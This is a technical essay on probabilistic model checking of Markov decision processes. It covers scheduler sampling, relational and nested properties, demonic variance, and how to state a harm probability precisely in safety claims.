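Henriques and colleagues argue that each round of learning improves the scheduler and that the process converges to the optimum. D'Argenio, Legay and colleagues (2014) reply in *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes* that it does not converge in general, because how often an action appears in harmful runs doesn't measure how harmful a scheduler is. They add that repeated tests against the threshold will eventually produce a false alarm.

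The deadline example, with its modes a and b, supports their doubts. With three steps allowed, choosing the mode by a fair coin toss at each step gives a harm probability of 0.546. Step 5 of the algorithm replaces the coin with a single fixed mode, which gives at most 0.5. The true worst case is 0.68, but it requires switching modes as the deadline approaches, and the algorithm considers only memoryless schedulers. All the requirements the algorithm handles have step limits, so it can underestimate the worst case whenever the state doesn't record how many steps are left.

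### Numbering schedulers

Legay and colleagues instead test many randomly chosen schedulers separately and keep the highest and lowest estimates. Their method needs no learning and includes schedulers that remember the whole path. A table with an action for every possible history would be far too large to store, so they represent each scheduler by a single integer.

Whenever a run reaches a choice, the simulator hashes this integer together with the states visited so far and uses the result to seed a random number generator, which picks the action. The same scheduler therefore always takes the same action after the same history, and a different integer gives an unrelated set of choices. A second generator, with a new seed for each run, draws the chance events.

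It would be simpler to give each scheduler its own fixed stream of random numbers and use the next one at each choice. But the third choice, for example, would then use the same number whatever chance had done before, so the scheduler couldn't react to events. The hash avoids this, and it needs almost no memory because the simulator can update it at each step:

new hash = (old hash · 2^b + new state) mod m

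Here b is the number of bits that describe a state, m is a large prime, and the scheduler's integer is the starting value. For a memoryless scheduler, the simulator hashes only the integer and the current state.

Sampling can also hash only what a component can observe, which gives a partly informed scheduler. No algorithm can compute the maximum over distributed schedulers in general, but sampling can still find harmful ones. *An Overview of Modest Models and Tools* (2022) describes using such sampling to find routes through sparse constellations of nanosatellites, with information distributed among the satellites.

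### The odds of finding a harmful scheduler

If a fraction g of all schedulers comes close enough to the worst case, then M random schedulers include at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − g)^M

In the three-state example, one of the four memoryless schedulers takes alpha and then gamma, so g = 1/4 and ten samples include it with probability about 0.94. With ten binary choices and one harmful sequence, g = 1/1024. A hundred samples include the harmful sequence with probability only about 0.09, and reaching 0.95 takes 3,067 samples.

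Simulating schedulers separately can reveal one that causes harm in every run. About one scheduler in a thousand does this, and a handful of runs under such a scheduler is enough to notice the harm. Uniform simulation spreads the harmful sequence over all the runs and estimates the probability of harm at 0.1%.

When many schedulers are tested, the highest estimate is especially likely to be too high by chance. With 18,445 runs per scheduler, each estimate has up to a 5% chance of being off by more than 0.01. Legay and colleagues warn that without a correction, the highest estimate tends to 1 as the number of schedulers grows, whatever the true values are.

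The simplest correction divides the permitted error probability d equally among the M schedulers:

N ≥ ln(2M/d) / (2e²)

For 100 schedulers, an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, this gives 41,471 runs each, or about 4.1 million in total. Legay and colleagues use the independence of the estimates to reduce this to 41,344 runs each. Because the number of schedulers, M, appears inside a logarithm, even 10,000 schedulers need only about 64,500 runs each.

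The largest experiment used a model of six tourists who must agree on a meeting place. The model has about 5 · 10¹⁶ states, too many for exact methods, but smaller versions give the correct answers. The lowest probability of meeting is 0.5 within 20 steps and 0.75 within 25. Sampling gave 0.496 and 0.745 in a few tens of minutes on a laptop. No scheduler can go below the true minimum, so these slightly low estimates are due to sampling error, and both are within the permitted error of 0.01.

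### Spending fewer runs on harmless schedulers

Giving every scheduler the same number of runs wastes most of the runs on schedulers that are clearly far from the worst case. The tourist experiment used a better method, which D'Argenio, Legay and colleagues later described in full. Suppose each round has a budget of 100,000 runs. The first round tests 317 schedulers with 317 runs each to roughly estimate the highest harm probability. If the highest estimate is 0.25, a scheduler with that probability causes harm about once in four runs, so the second round tries 25,000 new schedulers with four runs each and keeps those that caused harm at least once. Each later round divides the budget among the remaining schedulers and drops the half with the lower estimated harm probabilities, until the estimates are precise enough.

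In a model of a wireless network, simple sampling had required 4,000 schedulers with 67,937 runs each, or about 270 million runs per point on a graph. The new method needed 1.2 million.

It can also decide directly whether some scheduler exceeds a threshold, which is quick unless the threshold is close to the maximum. In a model of a wired network protocol with a maximum of 0.86, the test took 0.5 seconds for a threshold of 0.5 and 737 seconds for 0.85. Henriques and colleagues reported 1.7 and 35.9 seconds for the same thresholds using 20 parallel threads, so neither approach was faster for both.

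Sampling fails when harmful schedulers are very rare. D'Argenio, Legay and colleagues tested it on a self-stabilising algorithm, which returns to normal operation after a fault, and their estimates missed the true extremes by more than the stated error. They acknowledge that the confidence bounds, which concern only the schedulers in the sample, "imply nothing about how close they are to the true optima".

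More recent work has extended the method without removing this limit. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues sample schedulers to find the best trade-offs between several requirements, such as separate limits on two kinds of harm. They first select promising schedulers, then estimate their values from new runs so that luck in the selection can't bias the result. In their tests, it was usually better to try many schedulers with few runs each than few schedulers with many runs each.

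The sampling results varied widely in quality, measured as the factor by which the trade-offs found must be scaled to cover the best possible ones, so that 1 is perfect. In a treasure-hunting task with 26 million states, an exact tool gave no answer within an hour, while sampling finished in under 30 seconds with a factor between 1.7 and 3.1. In a task with breakable bottles and 41 million states, the factor was between 43 and 117. Without the reference values, an evaluator could not have told the good result from the bad one.

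### Refuting safety without proving it

Learning and sampling both give only lower bounds on V_max. Suppose the best scheduler found in the three-state example has an estimated harm probability of 0.271, with an error of at most 0.01. Then V_max is at least 0.261 with the stated confidence, which refutes a claim that it is at most 0.2. The refutation applies to the real system if the other parties could behave as this scheduler does using only the information they actually have.

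If the threshold is 0.3 instead, the same estimate proves nothing, because an untested scheduler might be worse. In this example we know that none is, but only because we can list all the candidates. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of sampling with constant memory. We could get around it if we knew how likely a random sample is to contain an optimal scheduler, but finding that probability is essentially as hard as the original problem. Their tool also numbers schedulers with 32-bit integers, which cover at most about 4.3 billion, so some schedulers may not have a number. A model with 33 states and two actions in each already has more memoryless schedulers than that.

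A search that finds no harmful scheduler still supports a weaker claim. If 3,000 random schedulers include no harmful one, and each had enough runs for harm to show, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 0.1% of schedulers are harmful. This may be reassuring if nobody is trying to cause harm, although the sampled schedulers choose actions by hashing random integers and real components don't. It is less reassuring against an opponent, who needs only one harmful scheduler, however rare.

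## What a reported safety probability says

In the three-state example, simulating one scheduler, searching through many schedulers and solving the Bellman equations can all produce 0.271. The simulation estimates how often one scheduler causes harm. The search shows that V_max is at least about 0.271, and solving the equations shows that no scheduler has a harm probability above 0.271. A reader who sees only "harm probability 0.271" can't tell which of these claims the evaluator is making.

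### A frequency, a bound or a degree of belief

For a specified scheduler, the probability of harm is the long-run fraction of runs that end in harm. That fraction is about 271 in 1,000 if every run takes alpha and then gamma, and about 100 in 1,000 if every run takes beta and then delta.

If the scheduler changes from run to run, the frequency of harmful runs may never settle. Suppose the safest scheduler controls the first 10 runs, the most harmful one the next 100, the safest one the next 1,000, and so on. The frequency then keeps swinging between about 0.116 and 0.255.

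An upper bound of 0.271 on the probability of harm can be reported without naming a scheduler because it holds for all of them. Even if the share of harmful runs keeps fluctuating, it can't stay above 0.271 in the long run. But the bound depends on which schedulers are allowed. If we know that gamma never follows alpha, the highest harm probability falls to 0.19. The bound also doesn't show how far below it the true value lies, so a system with an upper bound of 0.271 may cause harm in only 10% of its runs.

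To turn the range into a degree of belief, an evaluator has to assign probabilities to the schedulers. If they assign w to the most harmful scheduler and 1 − w to the safest, their degree of belief that the next run will cause harm is 0.1 + 0.171 · w. With w = 0.5, this is 0.1855, the midpoint of the range.

This belief isn't a frequency, because if one of the two schedulers controls all the runs, 1,000 runs will contain about 100 or about 271 harmful ones, and almost certainly not 186. The belief should also change with experience. After one harmful run, Bayes' rule raises the weight of the most harmful scheduler from 0.5 to 0.271 / 0.371, or about 0.73, and the probability of harm in the next run to about 0.225.

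The midpoint therefore depends on how the schedulers are weighted, which the range doesn't specify. Equal weights on the two extreme schedulers give 0.1855, but equal weights on all four memoryless deterministic schedulers give 0.18775. The midpoint also depends on the scale. At harm probabilities of 0.1 and 0.271, it takes an average of 10 and about 3.7 runs, respectively, to reach the first harmful run. The midpoint of those averages is about 6.8 runs, which corresponds to a harm probability of about 0.146.

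One modest argument for the midpoint is that an estimate of 0.1855 can't be wrong by more than 0.0855. This may be useful for a rough forecast, but it doesn't help a regulator whose limit is 0.2, because a system with that estimate may still have a harm probability of 0.271.

### Comparing two policies

Suppose the harm probabilities of policies A and B depend on one choice by the environment, such as whether a warehouse floor is dry or wet.

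| Floor | Harm under A | Harm under B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| dry | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| wet | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

The ranges are 0.1 to 0.3 for A and 0.2 to 0.4 for B. On any given floor, A is safer by 0.1, but because the ranges overlap, someone who saw only the ranges might conclude that neither policy is clearly safer.

If A runs in one warehouse and B in another, the floors can differ. A has a harm probability of 0.3 on a wet floor, and B has 0.2 on a dry floor. A's harm probability minus B's can be anything from −0.3 to 0.1, so A is no longer certain to be safer. An operator choosing a policy for one warehouse should compare the policies on the same floor.

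The two ranges don't contain enough information for this comparison. A policy with a harm probability of 0.4 on a dry floor and 0.2 on a wet one has the same range as B but is safer than A when the floor is wet. An evaluator who publishes only ranges omits information that an operator needs to choose between policies.

### The same scheduler or different ones

Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking for Relational Reachability*, study comparisons of this kind. A relational reachability property compares a weighted sum of probabilities with a constant:

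q₁ · Pr(reach T₁ from s₁ under σ₁) + … + q_m · Pr(reach T_m from s_m under σ_m) ≥ q

The comparison can also be "greater than", "equal", "different" or "equal up to a given error". Several terms may share a scheduler, or each may have its own.

In one of their tests, a robot follows a fixed route along the edge of a grid, and a janitor can block its way. The property is that the robot's probability of reaching its target is nearly the same whatever the janitor does. Checking this requires two schedulers, one for each janitor behaviour being compared. With a single scheduler, the two probabilities would be equal, so the property would be true of any robot. With two schedulers, it is true if the janitor starts in the far corner, from which they can't hinder the robot, and false if the janitor starts in a cell next to that corner, from which they can always stop it.

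To compare A and B on the same floor, we can build one model in which the environment first chooses the floor, and A or B is then selected with probability 1/2 each. The model has separate bad states for harm under A and harm under B. The probabilities of reaching these states are 0.05 and 0.1 on a dry floor, and 0.15 and 0.2 on a wet one. Because the environment chooses the floor before the policy is selected, it can't give A a wet floor and B a dry one.

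Gerlach and colleagues solve such problems by turning probabilities into expected rewards. A run receives each target's weight as a reward the first time it reaches that target, so the expected total reward equals the weighted sum of the probabilities. Here a run receives a reward of 1 for harm under A and −1 for harm under B. The highest expected total over all schedulers is −0.05, so A is safer under every scheduler. Each policy runs only half the time, so the difference in the probability of harm is twice as large, 0.1.

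Using the same scheduler in both terms doesn't always force the environment to make the same choice. Suppose two robots start in different places and both pass a junction, where the environment picks a risk of 0.1 or 0.3. A memoryless scheduler gives them the same harm probability. A scheduler with memory can pick 0.1 for runs from one starting place and 0.3 for runs from the other. Gerlach and colleagues prove that a single scheduler with memory can match any two separate schedulers if the starting states differ.

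This changed the verdicts in another of their tests, which used seven robot mazes from earlier research. In each maze, the property was that a robot is at least as likely to reach its goal from one location as from another, whatever scheduler controls it. The property was true in four of the mazes when the test considered only schedulers with one fixed action per state, but in none when it considered all schedulers.

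The junction also shows that comparisons between the robots' risks can depend on whether the environment chooses once or at every step, even without a deadline. In *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs*, Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2026) explain that for Markov chains with interval probabilities, choosing once corresponds to a memoryless scheduler and choosing at every step to one with memory. Each robot's harm probability ranges from 0.1 to 0.3 under both assumptions, but the two robots are guaranteed to face equal risks only if the environment chooses once.

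Sharing a scheduler can also make the computation much harder. Checking a relational property takes polynomial time if each probability has its own scheduler, but it is PSPACE-hard in general if many probabilities share one. The checker then has to track which targets a run has already reached, and m targets allow up to 2^m combinations. Checking takes polynomial time again if the number of different targets is limited or if every run stays forever in the first target state it reaches, as in the model with A and B.

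Some simple comparisons become harder when schedulers are restricted to one fixed action per state. Over all schedulers, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether two reachability probabilities can be equal. Over the restricted class, this problem is NP-complete, whether or not the two probabilities share a scheduler. The three-state example suggests why. A scheduler that picks the most harmful plan with probability 0.292 at the start, and otherwise the safest one, has a harm probability of 0.15. Varying the 0.292 produces every harm probability from 0.1 to 0.271, so an algorithm only needs to compute the two ends. With one fixed action per state, the only possible values are 0.1, 0.19 and 0.271, and finding the possible values in a large model may require a long search.

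The new method took five or six seconds for the robot and the janitor on a 100 by 100 grid, a model with about a million states. An older tool that considers only schedulers with one fixed action per state gave no answer within an hour, although both classes of schedulers give the same result for this property.

### Nested formulas

A PCTL formula can nest one P operator inside another, and each operator ranges over all schedulers separately. The whole formula can therefore be true even though no single scheduler makes it true.

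Suppose a robot is inside a building. At each step it can wait or leave, and once it has left, it stays outside. Consider the formula

¬P<1(□ (inside ∧ ¬P<1(◇ outside)))

where ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and" and □ means "always". P<1 is true only if every scheduler gives a probability below 1, so ¬P<1 means that some scheduler gives a probability of exactly 1. In words, the robot can stay inside for ever, and at every moment it could still get out.

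*Probabilistic model checking with PRISM* (Kwiatkowska, 2014) describes how model checkers evaluate such formulas from the inside out. The inner part, ¬P<1(◇ outside), is true inside the building because a robot that leaves reaches the outside with probability 1. The checker marks the state as satisfying this part. It then looks for a scheduler that always stays in marked states inside the building, and finds the one that always waits. The formula is therefore true, but its two operators rely on different schedulers, because a robot that always waits never leaves.

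The formula is false on the Markov chain induced by any fixed policy. A policy that stays inside with probability 1 has no chance of getting out, and any other policy violates the outer requirement. A designer who wrote this formula to ensure that the robot can always escape would learn only that an escape route exists. Like a low Q_min, this does not rule out a policy that never uses the route.

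According to Kwiatkowska, checking a formula with a new scheduler for each operator takes time linear in the formula's length and polynomial in the number of states. Finding one policy that satisfies a whole formula is harder. Trevizan (2017), in *Tableaux for Policy Synthesis for MDPs with PCTL* Constraints*, explains that when the algorithm reaches an inner P operator, whether that part is true depends on a policy it hasn't yet computed. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (2025) lists the problem as NP-complete for policies with one fixed action per state. For policies that can use memory and randomise, nobody knew whether any algorithm could always solve it.

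Another approach is to let formulas refer to particular schedulers, as in the logic HyperPCTL. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* (2020) proves that no algorithm can check all HyperPCTL formulas on MDPs. An evaluator with a finished policy can avoid these difficulties by fixing the policy before checking the formula. But if the environment still has choices to make, the inner and outer operators may be evaluated under different choices.

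### How far apart two runs can be

The range of an average doesn't show how much individual runs can differ. Piribauer (2024), in *Demonic variance and a non-determinism score for Markov decision processes*, measures this for any numerical result X of a run, such as a processing time or the cost of an accident. Ordinary variance is half the expected squared difference between two independent runs under the same scheduler. For demonic variance, each run may have its own scheduler, and we take the pair that makes the difference largest:

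demonic variance = highest value over σ₁ and σ₂ of ½ · E[(X₁ − X₂)²]

For a given pair of schedulers, with variances Var₁ and Var₂ and expected values E₁ and E₂, the expression equals

½ · (Var₁ + Var₂ + (E₁ − E₂)²)

The nondeterminism score then compares the demonic variance with the highest variance that a single scheduler can produce:

score = (demonic variance − highest variance) / highest variance

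Piribauer proves that the demonic variance is never more than twice the highest variance, so the score lies between 0 and 1.

He illustrates the measure with two communication protocols. In both, the expected processing time ranges from 1 to 3, depending on the scheduler, and the highest variance is 4. In one of them, a fast scheduler takes 0 units of time with probability 3/4 and 4 units with probability 1/4, while a slow scheduler has these probabilities reversed. Each has a variance of 3, so the demonic variance is ½ · (3 + 3 + 2²) = 5 and the score is (5 − 4) / 4 = 0.25. In the other protocol, the demonic variance is 4, so the score is 0. Although both protocols have the same range of expected times, Piribauer prefers the second because large differences between the nodes of a network require buffering and can cause lost messages.

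Demonic variance also limits how often the results of two runs can be far apart. The probability that they differ by d or more is at most 2/d² times the demonic variance. For a difference of 4 units, the limit is 10/16 for the first protocol and 8/16 for the second. The fast and slow schedulers of the first protocol reach its limit.

For a harm probability, the score gives no information beyond the range. Let X be 1 if a run causes harm and 0 otherwise. For two schedulers with harm probabilities p and r, half the expected squared difference is ½ · (p + r − 2pr). Over the range from 0.1 to 0.271, this is largest when both probabilities are 0.271, which gives about 0.198. The highest variance under a single scheduler is 0.271 · 0.729, also about 0.198. The score is therefore 0, even though the choice of scheduler can nearly triple the probability of harm.

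The score is also 0 whenever the highest harm probability is at most 0.5, as it should be in any system that people consider safe, so a score of 0 doesn't mean that the open choices are harmless. If the range extends from a value a below 0.5 to a value b above it, the score is (1 − 2a) · (2b − 1). For example, a range from 0.1 to 0.9 gives 0.64. A score of 1 means that some schedulers produce nearly the lowest expected value and others nearly the highest, with almost no randomness in the result.

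### What a safety claim has to include

Take the claim "the harm probability is 0.5" about the deadline example, in which a run repeatedly uses mode a or mode b. The number is correct as the highest probability of harm within two steps if the environment picks one mode and keeps it. But the claim leaves out all these conditions, and changing any one of them changes the result:

| Missing detail | Different assumption | Harm probability |
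|---|---|---|
| who chooses | a designer, who picks the safer mode b | 0.36 |
| how they choose | by a fair coin at each step | 0.49 |
| scheduler class | any memoryless scheduler, including biased coins | at most about 0.51 |
| fixed or repeated choice | the mode can change after the first step | at most 0.6 |
| horizon | ten steps instead of two | at most 0.893 |
| direction of the bound | the lowest value instead of the highest | at least 0.36 |

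An adequate report of a safety probability states whose choices the evaluator resolved and how, which schedulers the result covers, and whether those schedulers choose once or repeatedly. It also states how long a run lasts and whether the probability is an exact value, an upper bound or a lower bound. A comparison of policies must also state whether both faced the same choices, and a simulation estimate must include its error and confidence level.

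The worst case is the maximum probability of harm but the minimum probability of safety, so it is easy to use the wrong bound. If the maximum probability of harm, V_max, is at most 0.2, every scheduler keeps the probability of harm at or below 0.2. If the minimum, V_min, is at most 0.2, we know only that some scheduler does. Kwiatkowska calls the first case verification and the second strategy synthesis.

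As an example of a vague claim, take "this agent is 90% safe", made about the three-state example with the agent choosing in s0 and the environment in s1. The figure comes from V_min = 0.1, so it is correct only if the agent takes beta and the environment takes delta. A precise claim for the same agent would be:

When the agent takes beta in s0, the probability that a run reaches the bad state is at most 0.19, however the environment chooses between gamma and delta in s1. This holds even if the choice is random or depends on the run so far. The environment chooses at most once per run. The bound assumes that the model includes every possible action and that its transition probabilities are exact.

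The corresponding safety probability is at least 0.81, not 0.9.

The last sentence of the claim is necessary because a bound over all schedulers covers only the choices and probabilities in the model. If the risk in s2 were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the agent's highest harm probability would be 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.2 = 0.28. If the modeller had overlooked a third environment action in s1 that led to the bad state with probability 0.5 and otherwise to s2, the highest harm probability would be 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.55. Model checking can't reveal either mistake because it takes the model as given.
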